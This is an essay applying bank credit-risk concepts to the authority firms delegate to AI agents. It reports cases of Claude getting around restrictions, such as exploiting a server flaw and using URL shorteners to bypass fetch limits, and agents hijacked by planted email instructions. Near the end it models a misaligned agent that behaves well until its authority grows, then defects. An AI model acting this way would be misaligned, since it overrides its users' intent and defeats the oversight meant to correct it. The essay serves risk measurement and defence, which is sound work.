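# Credit-risk exposure concepts applied to the authority delegated to AI agents

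## What banks measure and what default would mean for an AI agent

Banks use credit-risk measurement to estimate how much they may lose when borrowers fail to repay. A bank calculates an average yearly loss from each borrower's chance of default, the amount at stake if that happens, and the share of that amount it would not recover. It holds capital to cover losses in worse-than-average years, and it limits how much it can lose to any one borrower.

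An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as making payments, editing records and running code. Whoever deploys an agent gives it delegated authority, meaning whatever it can do or commit without a person approving it first. This resembles lending, because the owner hands over the use of something valuable, hopes to gain by it, and cannot be sure how the other party will behave. The agent's model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer or user did not intend. Banks can put a single figure on the risk of thousands of loans of different sizes to borrowers of different quality, so perhaps a firm could do the same for its agents. This would be difficult because agents that run on one model can all fail together, and there is almost no record of losses to estimate from.

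### One loan

Suppose a bank grants a small manufacturer a $1 million credit line and the manufacturer has drawn $600,000 of it. The bank puts the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a set period, at 1% for the coming year.

The exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the bank would have at stake if the manufacturer defaulted. It is likely to exceed the $600,000 already drawn, because companies that are running out of cash tend to use their remaining credit. The bank therefore estimates the share of the unused $400,000 that the manufacturer will have drawn by the time of default, called the credit conversion factor. If that share is 50%, the EAD is $600,000 plus $200,000, or $800,000. The international rules on these estimates, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), also require a bank to allow for drawings after default.

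If the bank can expect to recover 60% of what it is owed by selling the manufacturer's machines, the loss given default (LGD) is the other 40%, or $320,000. The rules count economic loss, which includes the cost of collecting the debt and of waiting for it, so a borrower who repays every dollar after three years of lawsuits has still caused a loss.

Expected loss is the product of these estimates:

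EL = PD × LGD × EAD = 0.01 × 0.40 × $800,000 = $3,200 a year.

Banks treat this average loss as a running cost and cover it through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, describes this practice in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). Multiplying the three quantities gives the true average only if they are independent. If manufacturers draw more credit, and their machines sell for less, in years when more of them fail, the average loss is higher than $3,200.

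In any single year, though, this loan costs the bank either nothing or $320,000, never $3,200. Banks describe the bad outcomes with value at risk (VaR), the loss that they will not exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. For this loan, the 99% VaR is zero, since 99 years in 100 pass without a default, but the 99.9% VaR is $320,000. VaR is awkward for rare, large losses because changing the confidence level by less than a percentage point can move it from zero to the full loss. Expected shortfall (ES) is defined by the BIS as the average of all potential losses beyond the VaR. The worst 1% of outcomes for this loan consists entirely of the default, so the 99% ES is $320,000.

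### A thousand loans, and capital

If the bank made a thousand loans identical to this one, it would average ten defaults a year, for an expected annual loss of $3.2 million. If defaults were independent, the bank would see more than 21 in a year less than once in a thousand years, and its 99.9% VaR would be about $6.7 million.

But recessions hit many borrowers at once. The Basel model represents this with one common factor, roughly the state of the economy, which moves every borrower's chance of default. It converts the ordinary PD into the PD that would hold in a very bad state of that factor, the kind that comes once in a thousand years:

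PD in the bad state = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R measures how strongly the borrowers' fortunes move together. With R at 0.2, the formula turns a PD of 1% into about 14.6%. About 146 of the thousand borrowers default, and the bank loses about $47 million. The expected loss is still $3.2 million and each loan is unchanged; the only difference is that the borrowers are no longer independent.

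Capital absorbs losses above the average, and it is money that the bank's owners lose before its creditors do. In the Basel scheme, a bank covers expected loss out of income and provisions, and holds capital equal to the gap between expected loss and VaR. That gap is about $3.5 million for the independent borrowers and about $43 million for the correlated ones. Supervisors accept that losses will exceed VaR in very rare years, because holding capital against the loss of the entire loan book would tie up money unnecessarily. People disagree about whether capital has any counterpart for AI agents.

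The formula also assumes that a bank holds many small loans, so that losses specific to one borrower average out. One very large loan breaks that assumption, which is why there is a large-exposure limit. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* standard caps a bank's exposure to one borrower at 25% of its Tier 1 capital (its core capital, chiefly shareholders' money) and requires the bank to report any exposure of 10% or more. With Tier 1 capital of $50 million, the bank in the example could risk up to $12.5 million on one borrower. An $800,000 loan is far below that limit, but sixteen such loans to companies with the same parent would total $12.8 million and exceed it, because the bank must add up its exposures to connected counterparties. These are borrowers of which one controls the others, or whose finances depend on each other so closely that if one failed, the rest would probably fail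 too.

The cap does not depend on PD, so it is 25% for strong and weak companies alike. It is a backstop against the sudden failure of a borrower, including one the bank thought safe.

### When has an agent defaulted?

All of these measures depend on a bank being able to tell when a borrower has defaulted. Under the BIS rules, a borrower is in default when it is more than 90 days late on a material debt, or when the bank considers it unlikely to pay in full unless the bank takes steps such as seizing collateral. An overdraft customer counts as late from the day it exceeds a limit the bank has told it about. The second test involves judgement, but the signs the rules list for it leave records, such as the bank writing off part of the debt or selling it at a loss, or the borrower filing for bankruptcy. Two banks looking at the same account would therefore mostly agree on whether it is in default.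 This lets banks count defaults year by year, and the rules require at least five years of these counts to estimate a PD.

Misalignment has no such date. It is a property of a model, present before anything has gone wrong, and it may not show until an agent has the opportunity to act on it. Borrowers also hide their troubles, but the bank finds out sooner or later when a payment falls due, whereas an agent has no payment dates that would reveal its misalignment.

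*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a monograph by two researchers in the US Federal Reserve system, points out that testing has limited value because a system that can detect a test may behave differently during it than in real use. Nagaraj and Lee see no equivalent in banking. That seems slightly overstated, since some borrowers tidy up their accounts before an inspection, but doing so does not stop the 90-day count toward default.

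Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives an idea of how such problems come to light. The company, which develops the Claude models, described cases from its own testing and internal use in which Claude:

- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
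- worked around a restriction to reach data that was behind a token or a fee;
- used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal. For the banking analogy, the timing matters more than the damage. Each case involved an identifiable action, but the action does not establish why the model took it. A model that gets around a restriction may have aims of its own, or it may be pursuing its assigned task too zealously.

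The *Glossary* of the Delegation Risk Framework, an online proposal for budgeting the risks of handing work to AI, defines misalignment as a system having goals that don't match those of the person it works for, and defection as the system intentionally deviating from that person's goals. The banking measures need an event, so as a working definition, an agent defaults when it uses its authority against its user's intent. Its probability of default (PD) is the chance that it does so within a year. A misaligned agent that never acts on its aims has not defaulted, much as a company can be insolvent on paper and still pay its bills on time.

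This definition leaves out honest mistakes, such as misreading an invoice, which the Delegation Risk Framework counts separately as accidents. It does cover agents that an outsider has hijacked, so PD in this sense is somewhat broader than misalignment. If an attacker plants instructions in an email and the agent obeys them by sending money abroad, the agent has used its authority against its user's intent, even though its model may have no bad aims.

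A spending limit also cannot serve the same purpose for an AI agent that an overdraft limit serves in banking. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay within the limit on a corporate card and still exceed its purchasing authority. Suppose a company lets an agent spend $500 on office chairs and the agent buys $400 of gift cards. The purchase is within the limit, so someone has to look at it, work out what the company wanted and decide that the agent bought something else.

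That need for judgement is the definition's weakest point. Reviewers will agree about the gift cards but may well disagree about the URL shorteners, and they will never see some acts against a user's intent. Any count of agent defaults will therefore depend more on who is counting than a count of late payments does.

### Why anyone would want a single figure

In an EY and Oxford Economics survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 41% said their organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had the means to monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 3 December 2026).

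Trust in AI agents can fall as well as rise. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Of these, 56% already allowed some changes to live software systems after automated checks alone, with no human review, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Some industries barely let agents act: in the survey behind PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited them to looking things up.

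These percentages count permissions and don't measure how much a firm could lose. Neither does the number of agents it runs, since a thousand agents that can only read a stock list may pose less risk than one that can wire money. The total dollars delegated is not much better, because a well-tested agent whose payments the firm can reverse counts the same as an untested one whose payments it can't.

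Authority can also change while the number of agents stays the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, would run by default on three subscription plans in a mode that allows longer work without supervision. In Anthropic's own testing, this mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. So each agent gained authority, while the chance that a dangerous command would get through may have fallen. Counting agents can't show whether the overall risk rose or fell. That requires multiplying the amount at stake by the likelihood and the severity of a failure, as banks do for loans.

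### The example firm

The calculations for AI agents use an invented firm that runs 200 agents on two models. Its numbers are invented too, only to keep the calculations easy to follow.

| Feature of the firm | Value | Counterpart in banking |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on model A | 150 | Borrowers who share one source of trouble |
| Agents on model B | 50 | Borrowers who share another |
| What each agent may commit before a person reviews it | $50,000 | Credit line |
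| What each agent normally has in use | $5,000 | Amount drawn |
| Share of any loss that the firm recovers | 50% | Recovery rate, so LGD is 50% |
| Loss that the firm can absorb | $10 million | Capital |
| Chance that each model fails in a given year | 0.04% | PD |

The 0.04% applies to the model rather than to a single agent, because every agent that runs on a model shares its flaws. It amounts to one failure in 2,500 years. The bank in the loan example could check its 1% against years of missed payments, but nobody has a comparable record for a model, so the 0.04% is only an assumption.

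## The Delegation Risk Framework: adding up expected losses

The Delegation Risk Framework estimates an expected loss for each agent in a group and adds the estimates together, which is the simplest way to put one figure on the group. Ozzie Gooen wrote its roughly 100,000 words over a few days with substantial help from Claude, and it was online by the end of 2025. In its *About This Site*, Gooen describes the formulas and numbers as illustrative and unvalidated, and warns that the language model may have made up some details. The framework is still worth working through because it applies the banks' expected-loss sum to agents almost unchanged.

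Gooen calls each specific way that handing over a task could cause damage a harm mode. Leaking a client's data is one harm mode and deploying faulty code is another. The delegation risk is then:

Delegation risk = sum over all harm modes of (probability × damage)

In banking terms, the probability corresponds to the probability of default (PD), and the damage corresponds to exposure at default (EAD) multiplied by loss given default (LGD). Anyone using the formula therefore has to estimate the damage as a single figure, without separately estimating how much authority the agent would use or how much of the loss the firm could recover. An organisation then sets a risk budget, the largest delegation risk it will accept over a period, and compares the total risk with that budget.

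### The research assistant

Gooen's main example is a research assistant made of three agents. A summariser reads papers, a code deployer puts software into use, and a coordinator assigns work to the other two and grants them permissions.

| Agent | Harm | Probability | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misrepresents a paper's findings | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summariser | Leaks proprietary data | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
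| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong place | 0.01 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.005 | $100,000 | $500 |

The expected losses add up to $150 for the summariser, $1,100 for the code deployer and $520 for the coordinator, a total of $1,770 against a budget of $2,000 a month. The code deployer alone takes up 55% of the budget, so Gooen suggests checking code before deployment to lower the probability of harm, cutting the deployer's permissions to lower the damage, or having a person do that step.

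All of these inputs are guesses. Gooen also measures delegation risk in dollars per period but never gives the period for the probabilities in this example. If the 5% chance of buggy code is per month, the expected loss from buggy code is $1,000 a month. If it is per deployment, and the assistant deploys code 20 times a month, the expected loss is $20,000 a month, or ten times the whole budget. Banks avoid this confusion by always stating the period a PD covers.

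The Delegation Risk Framework also contains an arithmetic mistake. Gooen adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious deployments, which cuts the malicious-code line from $100 to $1, and gives the new total as $671. But taking $99 off $1,770 leaves $1,671. The $671 figure also leaves out the $1,000 for buggy code, which nothing in the example removes. The verifier therefore cuts the risk by less than 6%, not 62%, and an organisation with these numbers would do better to spend its money on catching ordinary bugs.

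The mistake also affects a comparison with nuclear power. A one-in-a-million chance per year of a $10 billion accident has an expected cost of $10,000 a year, which Gooen finds roughly comparable to about $8,000 a year for the research assistant. The assistant's correct total is about $20,000 a year, twice the figure for the plant. However, the framework's glossary gives the typical target for reactor core damage as between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 a year, which would put the plant at $100,000 to $1 million. The comparison is too loose to support a conclusion either way.

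### Trust scores are not shares of damage

Gooen also gives each link in the chain a trust score. The human's trust in the coordinator is 0.95, and the coordinator's trust in the code deployer is 0.85. The product is 0.8075, so Gooen concludes that about 19% of the potential damage from the deployer passes back to the human.

In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Inheritance Calculator*, a trust score is the probability that an agent behaves correctly. Multiplying the two scores gives the probability that both agents do, provided their failures are independent. That probability is 0.8075, so 19% is the chance that at least one agent fails, not the share of a loss that the organisation bears. If the deployer causes a $1 million breach, the organisation loses the full $1 million rather than $190,000, because no one else in the chain absorbs any of it.

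The framework's *Risk Inheritance Algorithms* describes other ways to combine the scores. One takes the lowest score in the chain, which here is 0.85. On Gooen's reading, switching to that rule would reduce the human's share of the damage from 19% to 15%, even though the breach would cost the same. The trust scores aren't used to calculate the $1,770, so a firm can ignore them and still use that total.

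### Accidents and defection

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition* divides the expected loss from each harm between accidents, which are honest mistakes, and defection, in which the system in effect pursues something other than its user's interests. In a simple example from the framework's *Delegation Accounting*, Alice entrusts a $1,000 gem to Bob, who has a 2% chance of losing it and a 1% chance of stealing it. The expected loss is $20 from Bob losing the gem and $10 from him stealing it, though either event would cost Alice the full $1,000.

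Alice would guard against the two differently, though, and so would a firm with agents. Testing and better models reduce accidents. Gooen argues that better models may increase defection, because a more capable system is also better at pursuing the wrong goal and at hiding it. Accidents leave traces in logs and tests, whereas a defecting agent may conceal its tracks. Applied to the research assistant, the split looks like this:

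| Agent | Accidents | Defection | Defection as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | $130 | $20 | 13% |
| Code deployer | $1,030 | $70 | 6% |
| Coordinator | $116 | $404 | 78% |
| Whole system | $1,276 | $494 | 28% |

Only the $494 corresponds to default under the working definition for agents. A firm that wanted a banking-style figure for misalignment would start with that amount and treat the other $1,276 as the cost of ordinary mistakes.

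It seems reasonable to worry more about the coordinator because it can grant permissions to the other agents. But the 78% depends almost entirely on one guess. Gooen puts the chance that the coordinator deliberately grants excessive permissions at 0.004, which, with damage of $100,000, adds $400 to the expected loss. Nobody has evidence that favours this estimate over 0.0004 or 0.04. At 0.0004, defection would make up 28% of the coordinator's risk and under 10% of the system's. At 0.04, the system's total would be $5,370, far over budget.

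Even the labels change between versions of the example. In the first version, the whole $100 line for a $1 million breach is labeled malicious code, but in the split version half of it is labeled an honest error. The totals still match because Gooen divided them up after the fact.

### Sharing out a risk budget

Banks divide risk budgets from the board down to business units and then to trading desks. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Euler Allocation* gives the example of an AI research organisation that does the same with a hypothetical risk budget of $10 million a year. Its code-generation team receives $2 million, of which $500,000 goes to a coordinator, $800,000 to a generator, $400,000 to a verifier and $300,000 to a human approval step. Gooen chose these four amounts to add up to $2 million and does not calculate how much any of the four components contributes to the organisation's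 total risk.

Euler allocation is a method for making that calculation, useful for risk measures that don't add up, such as the standard deviation, which describes how far losses typically stray from their average. Suppose one agent's monthly losses have a standard deviation of $3,000, another's have one of $4,000, and the two are uncorrelated. Their combined standard deviation is the square root of $3,000² + $4,000², or $5,000. This is less than $7,000, the sum of the two, because the agents' bad months seldom coincide.

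One way to calculate each agent's share of the $5,000 is to remove each agent in turn and see how far the total falls. It falls by $1,000 without the first agent and by $2,000 without the second, which leaves $2,000 of the risk unassigned. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) shows that for a broad class of risk measures, the amounts assigned this way never add up to more than the total and can add up to less.

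Euler allocation makes a small change instead. If the first agent's losses grow by 1%, the combined standard deviation rises by about $18, so its share is 100 times that, or $1,800. If the second agent's losses grow by 1%, the total rises by about $32, which makes its share $3,200. The two shares add up to exactly $5,000. In general:

Agent's share = covariance of the agent's loss with the total loss / standard deviation of the total loss

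If the two agents' losses were perfectly correlated, the total would be $7,000 and the shares would be $3,000 and $4,000, since there would be no benefit from diversification.

The shares are guaranteed to add up only if the risk measure is homogeneous of degree 1 (doubling every position doubles the risk) and differentiable (the risk changes smoothly as a position grows). Loans suit this well because a bank can lend a borrower 1% more. A firm can also raise an agent's spending limit by 1%, but it can't give an agent 1% more permission to delete a database. Gooen acknowledges that suitable measures for AI are lacking, citing Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which move in tiers.

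The Shapley value, which the Delegation Risk Framework's *Financial Risk Budgeting Methods* presents alongside Euler allocation, can handle such jumps. Each agent's share is the average amount it adds to the total across every order in which the agents could join. For the two agents above, the shares would be $2,000 and $3,000. The number of combinations doubles with each extra agent, and Gooen puts the practical limit for an exact calculation at about 25 agents. The example firm, with 200, would have to approximate.

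The research assistant needs neither method because its budget is for expected loss, and each agent's share of the total is its own expected loss. Euler allocation would matter if the firm budgeted for how much losses vary, or for a tail measure such as VaR.

Getting honest estimates is a harder problem for any risk budget. A team that reports a low risk for its own agents gets to run more of them, so it has a reason to underestimate. Gooen's *Core Concepts* for the Delegation Risk Framework lists incentives for honest reporting, independent verification, and a margin for unknown risks among the requirements for risk budgeting.

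### A correct average

As with the bank's thousand loans, correlation between failures doesn't change the total expected loss, which is the method's main strength. If a failing agent at the example firm uses its whole $50,000 limit and the firm recovers half, each agent has an expected loss of 0.04% of $25,000, or $10 a year, and all 200 together have an expected loss of $2,000 a year. If the agents failed independently, the firm would lose $25,000 about once every 12 or 13 years. If all 150 agents on model A fail together, the firm loses $3.75 million at once, but very rarely. The average loss is $2,000 a year in both cases.

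Correlated failures can still make the inputs wrong. The research assistant's verifier catches 99% of malicious code only if whatever made the code malicious doesn't also make it hard to catch. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglements*, Gooen gives the example of three safeguards that each stop 90% of threats. Together they would miss 0.1% of threats if they were independent, but they miss 5%, or 50 times as many, because they share blind spots. If the verifier's miss rate rose by the same factor, from 1% to 50%, the expected loss from malicious code would be $50 instead of $1. Gooen's verifier is formally verified code, meaning someone has proved mathematically that it meets its specification. That should help, but the proof doesn't show that the specification defines malicious code correctly.

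The larger objection is to using an average at all. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reject the formula that risk is probability times consequence, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. In the research assistant, a 2% chance of a $5,000 mistake by the summariser and a 0.01% chance of a $1 million breach by the deployer both appear as an expected loss of $100. Most firms could easily absorb the mistake, while the breach might close a small one. Kaplan and Garrick instead define risk as the full list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and plot it as a curve that gives the chance of losing more than any given amount.

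Gooen's method begins with a list of possible damages, which Gooen calls delegation exposure. The detail in this list is lost only when the firm adds up the expected losses and compares the total with its budget. A firm that uses the framework should therefore keep the list and look at the largest damages separately.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Calculator* runs 10,000 simulations and reports a range of outcomes, but the range shows only how unsure the user is about the average loss. Each simulation draws a probability and a damage and multiplies them, without simulating whether the harm occurs. For its default example, the calculator gives a mean of $222 a month, a median of $166 and a 95th percentile of $557, which Gooen describes as a one-in-20 month. The three harms in the example have monthly probabilities of about 5%, 1% and 8%, so if they are independent, about 87% of months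 would have no loss and the true median would be zero.

Gooen lists four difficulties in carrying financial methods over to AI:

- **Systematic failures.** Finance assumes random failures with known distributions, whereas AI failures come from bugs or misalignment. This is a little unfair to finance, since the Basel formula exists because borrowers fail together. It also leaves the average intact, provided the probabilities are right.
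- **Change over time.** An agent's past behaviour may not predict its future behaviour, because systems learn and adapt. That undermines the probabilities themselves. Gooen cites the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which relied on two or three years of data and lost 44% of its value in August 1998.
- **Emergence.** Agents working together may cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. A firm can add a line for joint harms, but only for those it has thought of.
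- **Unknown unknowns.** Gooen considers the uncertainty about AI greater than that in finance.

Kaplan and Garrick faced the last of these when critics said that a study of reactor accidents could never list every scenario. They responded by adding one more line, "other", and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. The evidence always includes the fact that nothing on that line has happened yet. For a reactor design that has operated for decades, this is some evidence that the probability is low, but for an agent running on a model released last month it is very little.

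## Exposure at default for one agent: the Nagaraj and Lee model

Gooen's single damage figure doesn't separate how much an agent can reach from how hard the harm is to undo. A firm would deal with the two differently: it can cut an agent's permissions to reduce its reach, and it can improve its backups or its payment recalls to make harm easier to undo. Nagaraj and Lee separate them in the first chapter of their monograph, a preliminary work that gives their own views and not those of the Federal Reserve. They take the banks' formula for expected loss and replace each term:

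Expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

The probability of harmful action replaces PD, severity replaces LGD, and blast radius replaces EAD. Blast radius covers the records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach.

The formula covers one session and one kind of harm at a time. A session might be a conversation with a customer in which the agent makes up to 12 consequential tool calls. Nagaraj and Lee treat lost dollars, exposed data and compliance breaches separately because they see no defensible way to convert one into another. This is also part of their argument that capital has no counterpart for agents. For lost money, the formula gives the exposure in dollars, as a bank's calculation does.

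### Probability and severity

If an agent has the same chance h of doing something harmful at each of T steps, its chance of doing so at least once in the session is:

Probability of harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)^T

The term (1 − h)^T is the probability that none of the T steps is harmful. If h is 0.004 and T is 12, the probability of at least one harmful action is 4.7%.

Doubling the number of steps to 24 slightly less than doubles this probability, to 9.2%, because some sessions that go wrong in the second half have already gone wrong in the first, and the formula counts them only once. Nagaraj and Lee say the probability rises "super-linearly", which would mean that it more than doubles. That could be true of an agent whose h rises as it works, perhaps because it picks up passwords along the way, but the formula holds h constant. They are still right that an agent that takes more steps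 between human checks is more likely to do harm.

Unlike a bank's PD, which covers a year, this probability covers a single session. An agent with a 4.7% chance of doing something harmful in each session would have a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 100 sessions. The probability also includes honest mistakes, which the working definition of an agent's default leaves out.

The formula for severity is:

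Severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverability)

Recoverability is the chance that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Suppose an agent sends $10,000 to the wrong account. If the firm has a 90% chance of noticing in time and a 60% chance of getting the money back if it does, recoverability is 54% and the severity is $4,600. Because the two chances multiply, recoverability is zero for an irrevocable payment, even if the firm is certain to notice the error in time.

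A bank's LGD is a share of the exposure, but severity in this model is an amount, so multiplying it by a blast radius in dollars would give dollars squared. The formula works if magnitude means the loss per unit reached, such as dollars per leaked record. At the example firm, an agent can lose any dollar within its reach, so severity is the LGD of 50%.

### Unused permissions as undrawn credit

An agent usually holds more authority than it uses. For example, an agent with permission to issue refunds may only answer questions. Nagaraj and Lee compare these dormant permissions to an undrawn credit line. An agent under attack may use them, so its exposure is larger than its everyday activity suggests. Nagaraj and Lee propose a capability conversion factor, the counterpart of a bank's credit conversion factor, to convert dormant permissions into an amount at stake, but they give no value for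 it.

At the example firm, each agent normally has $5,000 in use and can commit another $45,000 before a person reviews it. With an assumed conversion factor of 80%:

EAD = $5,000 + 0.8 × $45,000 = $41,000

The 200 agents together have an EAD of $8.2 million. With a PD of 0.04% and an LGD of 50%, the fleet's expected loss is $1,640 a year. The earlier figure of $2,000 was based on the assumption that a failing agent would use its whole limit.

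| Share of unused authority that a failing agent uses | EAD per agent | EAD of the fleet | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $1.0 million | $200 |
| 48% | $26,600 | $5.3 million | $1,064 |
| 80% | $41,000 | $8.2 million | $1,640 |
| All | $50,000 | $10.0 million | $2,000 |

A firm that looked only at what its agents normally do would estimate its expected loss at $200, about an eighth of the figure with an 80% conversion factor. But raising the conversion factor from 48% to 100% less than doubles the expected loss. The firm's guess at the PD could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so it would gain little from refining a rough conversion factor.

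The 48% comes from bank lending. In *EAD Calibration for Corporate Credit Lines*, Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2009) studied 696,445 credit lines from Spain's credit register, which records nearly all corporate lending in the country. Of these, 4,289 belonged to companies that defaulted. On average, these companies drew 59.6% of their unused credit by the time they defaulted. The share was 48% for credit unused one year before default and 76% for credit unused five years before. The one-year figure is lower partly because companies approaching default have often drawn much of their credit already. The paper also reviews three earlier studies of North American borrowers, which found averages of 39%, about 43% and just over 60%.

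All of these averages are below the 80% assumed for the example firm, but some of the reasons borrowers hold back suggest a higher figure for agents. In the year before default, companies that had pledged collateral drew 31% of their unused credit, compared with 52% for those that had not, perhaps because they hoped to keep the collateral. The largest credit lines also had the lowest figures, possibly because big companies can raise money elsewhere. A hijacked agent has no collateral to protect, and an attacker has little reason to take only half the money. However, a firm may notice an unusual payment and stop the agent before it reaches its limit. The 80% is a guess that partly allows for this.

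The Spanish figures also show that borrowers get into trouble gradually. Companies that defaulted were using about 25% more of their credit lines than other companies five years beforehand, and 75% more in the year of default. Zhao, Dwyer and Zhang, in *Usage and exposures at default of corporate credit lines*, found that mid-sized American companies also drew more as default approached. A bank can treat rising use as a warning and respond to it. In *Empirical Analysis of Corporate Credit Lines* (2009), also by Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina, companies that had defaulted before drew less on their credit lines, which the three economists take as a sign that bank monitoring restrains borrowers. An agent, however, could go from normal use to its full limit in minutes, leaving little time to notice a trend.

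A borrower can't draw more than its credit limit unless the bank lets it. When the Spanish data gave a conversion factor above 100%, Jiménez and colleagues attributed this to data problems and rounded it down. For an agent, though, a figure above 100% could also be real. Nagaraj and Lee include privilege escalation, in which an agent gains permissions that nobody gave it, among the ways that exposure grows under attack. If an agent with a $50,000 limit found the password to an account holding $200,000, its EAD could exceed its limit.

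### When everything gets worse together

The banks' formula is exact only if its terms are independent. The terms are dependent when exposure tends to be highest just as failure is most likely, which banks call wrong-way risk. Suppose a company sells a bank insurance against a fall in the company's own share price. If the company nears collapse, the insurance becomes very valuable just as the company becomes unable to pay out.

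The Basel Committee, in *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), calls this "specific wrong-way risk" because it comes from the nature of the transaction. General wrong-way risk arises when borrowers' chances of default move with the market as a whole. Under *Article 291 Wrong-Way Risk* (2013), part of the European Capital Requirements Regulation, wrong-way risk is specific if the bank expects its exposure to a counterparty to be high when that counterparty's PD is also high.

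Nagaraj and Lee argue that the problem is more severe for agents because a single hijacking can worsen all three terms of the formula. The attacker makes harmful actions more likely, may suppress the logs that would reveal them, and may gain access to more systems.

They tested this with a simulation of 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, in which an attack affected 3% of sessions. They set these values for financial harm:

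| | Normal session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action at each step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Resulting chance over 12 steps | 4.7% | 91% |
| Recoverability | 85% | 25% |
| Blast radius, relative to normal | 1 | 2.5 |

An attack makes a harmful action about 19 times as likely over the session, raises the unrecovered share from 15% to 75%, and multiplies the reach by 2.5. The expected loss of a session under attack, by the formula, is therefore about 240 times that of a normal one. The simulation also included irreversible transfers, which had a median of $80,000 and were much more likely under attack.

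Without safeguards, the expected loss was $1,775 a session. Multiplying the factors' averages, as if they were independent, gave $838, less than half as much. The 99% VaR was $16,764, and the 99.9% VaR was $373,084, or 210 times the expected loss. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

All of the parameters are illustrative, as Nagaraj and Lee repeatedly say. Elsewhere in the chapter they consider a deployment with a million sessions a year, which would lose almost $1.8 billion a year at $1,775 a session. No firm would run such an agent without safeguards. The simulation can't be evidence that attacks worsen all three factors, because Nagaraj and Lee assumed that they do. It shows how much error the assumption of independence can cause if attacks do have that effect. A firm can avoid the error fairly easily by estimating the loss separately for normal sessions and for sessions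 under attack, then weighting each estimate by how often that kind of session occurs.

The expected loss of $1,640 at the example firm has the same weakness. Its conversion factor allows for an agent using more of its authority when it fails, but the LGD stays at 50%. If an attacker who emptied an agent's budget also made the money harder to recover, raising the LGD to 75%, the expected loss would be $2,460.

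### What safeguards can do about irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee then added safeguards to the simulation to test whether these could bring the worst losses below $2,500 a session. Enough human review and reversibility brought the 99% VaR below that limit, but the 99% ES, which started at about $166,000, always stayed above it. Safeguards made the irreversible transfers rarer, but each one still cost tens of thousands of dollars, and ES depends on the size of the losses beyond the VaR.

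In the worst case Nagaraj and Lee considered, irreversible transfers occur in about 0.59% of sessions and each costs at least $50,000. If nothing stops them, sessions with such transfers make up 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, so the average loss in that worst 1% is at least about $30,000, even if the firm eliminates every other kind of loss. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the firm has to make these transfers impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to send them. This is equivalent to a bank cancelling an unused credit line.

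This conclusion assumes that human review can't stop an irreversible transfer. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this may not hold for every system, and it doesn't hold in their own simulation, where a reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful actions they look at. But relaxing the assumption doesn't help much. With the full range of transfer sizes, irreversible transfers alone produce a 99% ES of about $148,000, so review would have to stop more than 98% of them to meet a $2,500 limit. That might be feasible if a person had to approve every large transfer, but then the agent would no longer have the authority to make one by itself.

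### A misaligned agent that can wait

In the simulation, attacks arrive at random, and agents with large budgets are no more likely to suffer one than agents with small budgets. This is doubtful for attackers, who presumably prefer richer targets, and even less plausible for an agent whose own model is misaligned. Such an agent might behave well while it has little authority, because acting on its aims would achieve little and it would probably lose the authority it has. It might then act once it has more authority, which would make its PD depend on its EAD.

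If the example firm raised an agent's limit from $50,000 to $500,000, and the agent used its whole limit, the expected loss at a PD of 0.04% would rise from $10 to $100 a year. But if the PD rose in proportion to the limit, to 0.4%, the expected loss would be $1,000, a hundredfold increase from a tenfold increase in the limit. A firm that had estimated the PD from agents with small limits would underestimate this loss.

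Banks see a version of this in "bust-out" fraud, described in the Federal Reserve's *Payment Default Scheme*. A fraudster opens credit accounts under an invented identity and pays every bill on time and in full to build a good record. That record typically leads to higher credit limits, and the fraudster then uses up the credit and disappears. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019) explains that traditional fraud detection may not flag such accounts because they can behave like legitimate ones. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models the general problem, in which one party has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other party builds a reputation by behaving reliably, and in some circumstances it gains by later betraying the trust it has earned.

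A rough calculation shows when waiting would pay for a misaligned agent. Suppose that what it could achieve is proportional to its authority, that its authority grows by a fraction g each year, and that there is a probability r each year that the firm replaces it or takes its authority away. Waiting a year is better than acting now if:

(1 − r) × (1 + g) > 1

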